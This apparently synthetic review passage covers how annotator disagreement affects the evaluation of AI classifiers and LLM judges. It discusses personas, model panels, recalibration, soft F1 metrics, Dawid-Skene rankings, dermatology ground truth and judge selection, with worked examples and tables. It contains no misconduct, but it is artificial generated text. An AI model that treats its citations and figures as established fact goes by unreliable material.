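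The personas also did not correspond well to the people they described. In the chatbot data, seven of the eight human annotators most closely resembled the same persona, and six personas were nobody's closest match. In the Brexit data, a persona described as a Muslim migrant resembled two annotators from the Western comparison group. The prompt may have caused some of the mismatch in the Brexit data. In a sample prompt, the model had to judge whether a tweet expresses hate "towards Brexit", while the human annotators had judged hate speech in tweets about Brexit and immigration. Demographic descriptions also have limited value, because they hardly improved predictions for new annotators even when Orlikowski and colleagues trained a model on real labels.

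### Disagreement between different models

A panel of different language models may be more informative than one model playing several people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree with one another much more on texts that divide human annotators. The researchers measured disagreement by Gini impurity, the chance that two labels drawn at random with replacement from the models' answers differ. They also compared each model with a human annotator whose labels they had set aside, and found that the two agreed much less on texts that divided the other annotators.

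They conclude that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguous texts or instructions, not from errors peculiar to the models. However, a text that requires obscure knowledge could also divide both people and models because some of each get it wrong. The result supports using a panel to find texts that people are likely to dispute. It does not show that the share of models choosing a label matches the share of people who would choose it, and models that make the same mistakes can all agree where people do not.

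### What recalibration repairs

Recalibration can make a model less confident on average without identifying the items that people dispute. Suppose a model with two labels to choose from assigns a confidence of 0.95 to its label for a comment that divides people evenly and 0.90 for one on which everyone agrees. Temperature scaling with T = 3 lowers these to 0.73 and 0.68. The disputed comment still has the higher confidence, and no other temperature would change the order. With three or more labels, a single temperature can reorder some items, but it adds no information about which ones people dispute.

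Ibrahim and Zaki fitted temperatures on three tasks and tested them on 15 others. The median ECE of Llama 4 Scout fell from 0.312 to 0.060, below Opus 5's unscaled median. The fitted temperature was 8.4, which turns a stated confidence of 0.80 into 0.54 and one of 0.95 into 0.59. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving nearly every answer a similar, modest confidence. Scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it would not change a rank correlation like those in the politeness test.

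More flexible methods can change how texts rank by uncertainty. Inoshita and colleagues used isotonic regression to fit a separate rising curve for each emotion, so one text's total uncertainty can rise or fall relative to another's. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human distributions, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Before recalibration | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
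|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression helped three models and made the fourth slightly worse. It reportedly also improved the correlation between the models' entropy and people's, but every recalibrated model remained far from the trained RoBERTa, which scored 0.299. Divergence is also a poor measure of how well a model ranks texts by how much people disagree about them. Before recalibration, Qwen3-8B had a much lower divergence than GPT-5.4-mini, but their correlations with human entropy were almost the same (0.235 and 0.228). Qwen3-8B avoided large errors by choosing "neutral" more often than people did.

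An evaluator can test the ranking separately to find out whether recalibration is likely to be enough. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) proposes such a test for tweets that five people had checked for enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated part. For each vote, it takes the probability that the model gave to the opposite answer. It then calculates how unusual the vote was for that annotator, given how the other four voted and how the annotator usually votes in such cases. The score is the rank correlation between the two. A model whose probabilities all lie between 0.4 and 0.6 can still score well, and so need only recalibration, if it gives the least probability to the most unusual votes.

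Kohli's experiments with soft labels suggest that training on labels from the task is more promising when the ranking itself is poor. RoBERTa's lead in the emotion study is also some evidence for this, though part of that lead may come from texts it had already seen.

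## How annotator variation changes accuracy scores and model rankings

If 60% of annotators would call each comment in a set toxic, a model that always answers "toxic" has an accuracy of 100% against the majority labels but matches only 60% of the individual judgments. No model that gives one answer per comment could match more. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree 52% of the time, and a coin flip would match 50% of the judgments. As the split approaches even, the model's and the annotators' rates also fall towards 50%, so *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an expert may score no better than a random labeller when the correct answer is very uncertain.

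Scoring against individual labels doesn't always change which model comes first. If every comment has two possible labels and a majority share of m, and a model matches the majority on a share a of the comments, its accuracy against individual labels is

a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m)

This rises with a, so the models keep their order. When m is 0.6, accuracies of 90% and 85% become 58% and 57%.

The models' ranking can reverse when some comments are more divisive than others. For example, suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on 60 of 100 comments and agree unanimously on the other 40. Model A matches the majority on all 60 divisive comments but on only 30 of the unanimous ones. Model B matches it on 45 of the divisive comments and all 40 unanimous ones.

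| Model | Accuracy against majority labels | Accuracy against individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 66% |
| B | 85% | 73% |
| Always gives the majority label | 100% | 76% |

When a model is scored against majority labels, every mistake lowers its accuracy by the same amount. If it is scored against individual labels instead, a mistake on a comment that annotators split 60/40 lowers the score only a fifth as much as one on a unanimous comment, because the model's answer still matches 40% of the labels and the majority answer would have matched only 60%.

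### Removing annotators' own inconsistency

Some of the labels that a model contradicts are slips, or answers that the same annotator would change on another day. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed removing them before scoring a classifier. They scored it against each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they labelled the item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

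If a person gives the other label with probability p, their two answers to a yes-or-no question differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p). An evaluator who observes r can therefore calculate

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If a share s of the labels are "toxic", the share of annotators whose primary label is "toxic" is then

(s − p) / (1 − 2p)

Gordon and colleagues applied this to the Jigsaw toxicity data, which has 1.8 million comments and about 100,000 repeated labels. When the same person labeled a comment twice, and 55% to 60% of annotators had called that comment toxic, the two answers differed 29.1% of the time. This gives a p of about 0.18, which changes a 60/40 split to 65/35.

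The correction gives different results for the two earlier comments that both split annotators 60 to 40. On the first, everyone is unsure and answers "toxic" 60% of the time, so p is 0.4 and the corrected share is 100%. On the second, two communities have nearly settled views, and the corrected share is about 61%. But few people label the same comment repeatedly, so Gordon and colleagues estimated p from all comments with similar vote shares. Their method would give both comments a corrected share of 65%.

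To find out how much disagreement limits performance, they scored a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label. It would score perfectly against majority labels on all five tasks in the table. Recall is the share of "toxic" labels that the classifier matches. ROC AUC is the chance that a toxic comment gets a higher score than an acceptable one, with ties counted as half.

| Task | Measure | Against all individual labels | After removing inconsistency |
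|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Toxicity | Recall | 0.413 | 0.494 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Word meanings | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

A toxicity classifier with a then-popular design had a ROC AUC of 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 against primary labels. Its precision, the share of its "toxic" answers that were right, barely changed (0.527 to 0.514), but its recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499. Many of the "toxic" labels are on comments that most annotators found acceptable, so a classifier that follows the majority misses them.

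The paper's best-known comparison, from 0.95 to 0.73, is between two different classifiers. A published model scored 0.95 against majority labels, and the hypothetical classifier scored 0.73 after correction. Gordon and colleagues describe the corrected scores as the highest any classifier could reach. This is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, because a model that ranked comments by the share of annotators who find them toxic would score higher than one that only outputs yes or no.

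The correction is also uncertain. Where nobody had labelled an item twice, Gordon and colleagues predicted each person's labels from other people's and treated the prediction errors as inconsistency, so a stable opinion that few others share counts as inconsistency. On the toxicity data, this method gave a ROC AUC of 0.806 instead of 0.734, a larger difference than the correction had made in the first place. In a check on 2,662 cases where someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, the correction removed 27% of the error in accuracy and 36% of the error in ROC AUC. Gordon and colleagues corrected the score of only one trained model, so their results show how far a score can fall but not whether the best model changes.

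### Metrics that compare whole distributions

Accuracy does not measure how a model divides its probability among the labels. When Bisharat and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the cyberbullying data, the model's predictions moved much closer to the label distributions, but its accuracy did not change. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) compared 14 training methods on six datasets, using six metrics, to find out which methods and metrics suit data with label variation.

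Two of the metrics were the usual accuracy and F1 scores, and two came from earlier work on disagreement. One of these was 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the other was the correlation between the entropies of the predicted and human distributions. Kurniawan and colleagues added two "soft" F1 scores based on fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong partly to several categories. If P is the share of people who choose label k for item i, and Q is the model's prediction of that share, then

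soft micro F1 = 2 Σᵢₖ min(Pᵢₖ, Qᵢₖ) / Σᵢₖ (Pᵢₖ + Qᵢₖ)

The other new metric, soft macro F1, calculates this separately for each label and averages the results, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

Suppose annotators may choose several emotions for a comment, and 60% choose anger, 50% sadness and 10% joy, while the model predicts 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The smaller of the share and the prediction is 0.6 for anger, 0.3 for sadness and 0.1 for joy, which add up to 1.0. The shares and the predictions each add up to 1.2, so the score is 2 × 1.0 / (1.2 + 1.2) = 0.83.

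When each person chooses exactly one label, the formula reduces to the average overlap between the two distributions, which Kurniawan and colleagues call soft accuracy. It can rank models differently from ordinary accuracy. Suppose people split 50%, 40% and 10% across three labels. A model that predicts 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 is correct under ordinary accuracy, because it gives the most common label the highest probability, and its soft accuracy is 0.7. A model that predicts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 is incorrect under ordinary accuracy but has a higher soft accuracy of 0.9.

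Soft accuracy equals 1 minus the distribution error that Baan and colleagues used, so when there are few labels, it can also score an overconfident forecast higher than the correct one.

Soft labels and disaggregated annotations, which keep each person's label separate, were the best training methods across the metrics. They performed almost equally well, which is unsurprising because the two methods have the same average penalty when training uses cross-entropy and every item has the same number of labels. Kurniawan and colleagues also trained models directly on the soft metrics, but those models did worse. One possible reason is that soft accuracy rewards forecasting the median share rather than the mean. If a network gives the same forecast for three comments with "toxic" shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the best forecast for soft accuracy is 0.9, although the average share is 0.7.

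To choose between the metrics, Kurniawan and colleagues asked experts which of the models' predicted distributions they preferred. In their 2025 preprint, a soft metric matched these preferences best, but they called the correlation "modest" and said better metrics were needed. The published version describes soft micro F1 only as one of the best metrics. Experts' preferences are also indirect evidence, since a distribution that looks right to an expert may still lead to poor decisions.

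### When a different way of combining labels changes the ranking

Evaluators also use human ratings to rank chatbots and other AI systems, and the ranking may depend on how they combine the ratings. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing majority votes with a version of the Dawid-Skene model. The model estimates each annotator's confusion matrix and the probability that a response is incorrect, partly correct or correct. These outcomes are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 point, and the response earns the expected value. A response with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 earns 0.65, whereas a majority vote would give it 0, 0.5 or 1. A system's score is the average over its responses.

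The researchers compared this method with majority voting on four datasets.

| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Largest change in a score | Systems that changed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | 0.144 | 0 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 2 | 8 | 0.039 | 0 |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 0.044 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 0.148 | 5 |

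Annotator variation changed the scores on the first three datasets but not the rankings. On MSLR, the rankings changed only by two swaps between neighbouring systems and one broken tie. Each system had only four to eight responses, so moving one response up by half a point could raise a system's score by as much as 0.125. The two annotators disagreed on 12 of the 39 responses, so the "majority" score for those responses depended on a tie-breaking rule.

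Bonagiri and colleagues also measured stability, or how little a ranking changes when the evaluator keeps only a random subset of the annotators. On MT-Bench, the average standard deviation of a system's rank was 0.26 places with majority voting and 0.20 with their method. On MSLR, their method was less stable, at 0.59 places compared with 0.50 for majority voting. All methods were perfectly stable on the other two datasets, where two systems were far apart.

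They argue that majority voting must be unstable whenever a single vote decides the label of at least one item. The ConvAbuse result contradicts this, because a changed label reorders two systems only if it moves a score by more than the gap between their scores. Their simulations support this explanation. With 40% adversarial annotators, the squared error in majority-vote scores was about four times as high as with none, but 98.8% of rankings were still correct.

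The original MT-Bench annotators compared pairs of responses, and the researchers counted a win as "correct", a tie as "partly correct" and a loss as "incorrect". A response can beat a weak opponent and lose to a strong one, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from different opponents. In the closest pair of models, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.847 to 0.840, but GPT-3.5 Turbo came first when ties counted as wins.

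A stable ranking can also depend on whom the project recruited. In the earlier example of groups A and B, cutting A's share of the pool from 60% to 30% changed the majority label from "toxic" to "acceptable". If every comment in a set divides people this way, the same change reverses the ranking of two models, one that always answers "toxic" and one that always answers "acceptable". Large random subsets of the first pool would rarely show this reversal, because most would have about the same mix of groups as the full pool.

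### Skin conditions with uncertain diagnoses

Doctors often record several possible diagnoses in order of plausibility, but an ordinary evaluation keeps only the top diagnosis from their combined list. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) measured how this affects the evaluation of four skin-condition classifiers. In one case, six dermatologists' rankings put hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, slightly ahead of melanoma. Model A's top three predictions included hemangioma but not melanoma, while model B's included both. An evaluator who kept only hemangioma would count both models as correct.

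Stutz and colleagues instead drew 1,000 sets of plausible weights for the conditions, based on the dermatologists' rankings, and calculated how often a model's top three conditions included the one with the highest weight. Model B's score was almost 1, but model A's was 0.70 with one statistical model of the rankings and 0.52 with another.

Accuracy on the whole test set varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. The top condition was considerably uncertain in at least a quarter of cases, and the usual single-label evaluation typically overestimated accuracy. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but the risk level, which often determines whether a patient should see a specialist, remained unclear in many cases.

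These figures depend on how much the evaluator trusts the dermatologists. With complete trust, the weights no longer vary and the uncertainty disappears. Since nobody knows the right level of trust, Stutz and colleagues reported results for a range of levels.

The adjusted accuracy can also overlook ambiguity that no number of dermatologists would remove. If thousands of them established that hemangioma deserved 51% of the weight and melanoma 49%, hemangioma would rank first in nearly every draw. So the researchers also tested whether a model's top two or three conditions were the same set as the dermatologists'. Scores were far lower on this test, and the order of the four classifiers changed. A developer choosing between them would have to decide whether the second and third diagnoses matter, as they do when one of them is melanoma. The prediction sets that Stutz and colleagues calibrated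 to single labels had a similar problem, because they left out conditions that experts considered possible.

Models can score low on disputed images even when the label is not one of several reasonable answers. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined skin images that neural networks consistently misclassified. Dermatologists' agreement with the labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61 on a control set and 0.08 on the misclassified images. Their agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa, fell less, from 0.456 on the control set to 0.275 on the misclassified images. The study attributes the errors to the images' intrinsic difficulty. But if the dermatologists agreed with each other more than with the labels, some images may have misled them in the same way, or some labels may be wrong.

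Comparing a model with a dermatologist on the same cases makes a low score easier to interpret. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses cases that three dermatologists reviewed, so an evaluator can leave one out and compare that person with the models. Only 78 of the 318 gradable cases met the requirements for usable labels. These had more diagnoses per case than the excluded cases, and the dermatologists were less confident about them. Both models and dermatologists may therefore score lower on them than on ordinary cases.

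### AI judges and raters who would accept several answers

Developers increasingly use a language model to judge other models' outputs, and they choose the judge by its agreement with human ratings. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that this method can select a poor judge when raters who would accept more than one answer must choose only one.

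Suppose that 30 of 100 raters would accept only "toxic" for a comment, 30 would accept only "not toxic", and 40 would accept either. If those 40 choose "not toxic" when forced to pick one, only 30% of the ratings are "toxic", although 70% of the raters would accept that label. An AI judge might accept the labels at the same rates as the raters but choose "toxic" whenever it accepts both. It would answer "toxic" 70% of the time and appear to disagree with the human majority. A judge that rejected "toxic" 70% of the time would appear to match the raters perfectly. The difference can't be determined from single answers, because 30 raters who accept only "toxic" and 70 who accept only "not toxic" would produce the same ratings.

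Guerdan and colleagues tested five judges on the Civil Comments toxicity data. They measured how often each judge agreed with the human raters on whether to allow or block a comment. A comment was blocked if at least half the raters would accept the label "toxic". Each rater gave only one answer per comment, so they assumed different values for the chance that a rater who had not chosen "toxic" would also have accepted it.

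| Assumed chance | Judge with the highest agreement with majority labels | Judge with the most matching decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 0.61 | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 0.61 |
| 10% | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 0.66 | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 0.66 |
| 20% | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 0.68 | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 0.68 |
| 30% | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 0.55 | Mistral Small: 0.84 |
| 40% | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 0.42 | Mistral Small: 1.00 |

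The researchers report that the usual method can select a judge that performs 34% worse than the best one. This matches the 30% row, where 0.55 is about 34% below 0.84. The selection error is zero at 20% or below and 58% at 40%. The ranking therefore reverses only if raters are fairly willing to accept a second answer, which these raters were not asked about.

Mistral Small's perfect score may also be misleading. At an assumed chance of 40%, a comment reaches the threshold for blocking once a sixth of raters choose "toxic". If nearly all the test comments reached that threshold, a judge that blocked everything would look perfect. Mistral Small's score of only 0.06 at an assumed chance of 0% fits this explanation.

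Replacing majority labels with label distributions does not reliably solve the problem. The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. In one order it selected Claude Sonnet 3.5 at every assumed chance, and in the other it selected Mistral Small, even at an assumed chance of 0%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that two performance measures are guaranteed to rank all judges the same way only if one always rises when the other does.

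A more direct remedy is to have raters mark every answer they would accept, or to give them a "maybe" option for cases where both answers are reasonable. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item with such an option was enough to select judges as good as those selected with three ratings per item without it.
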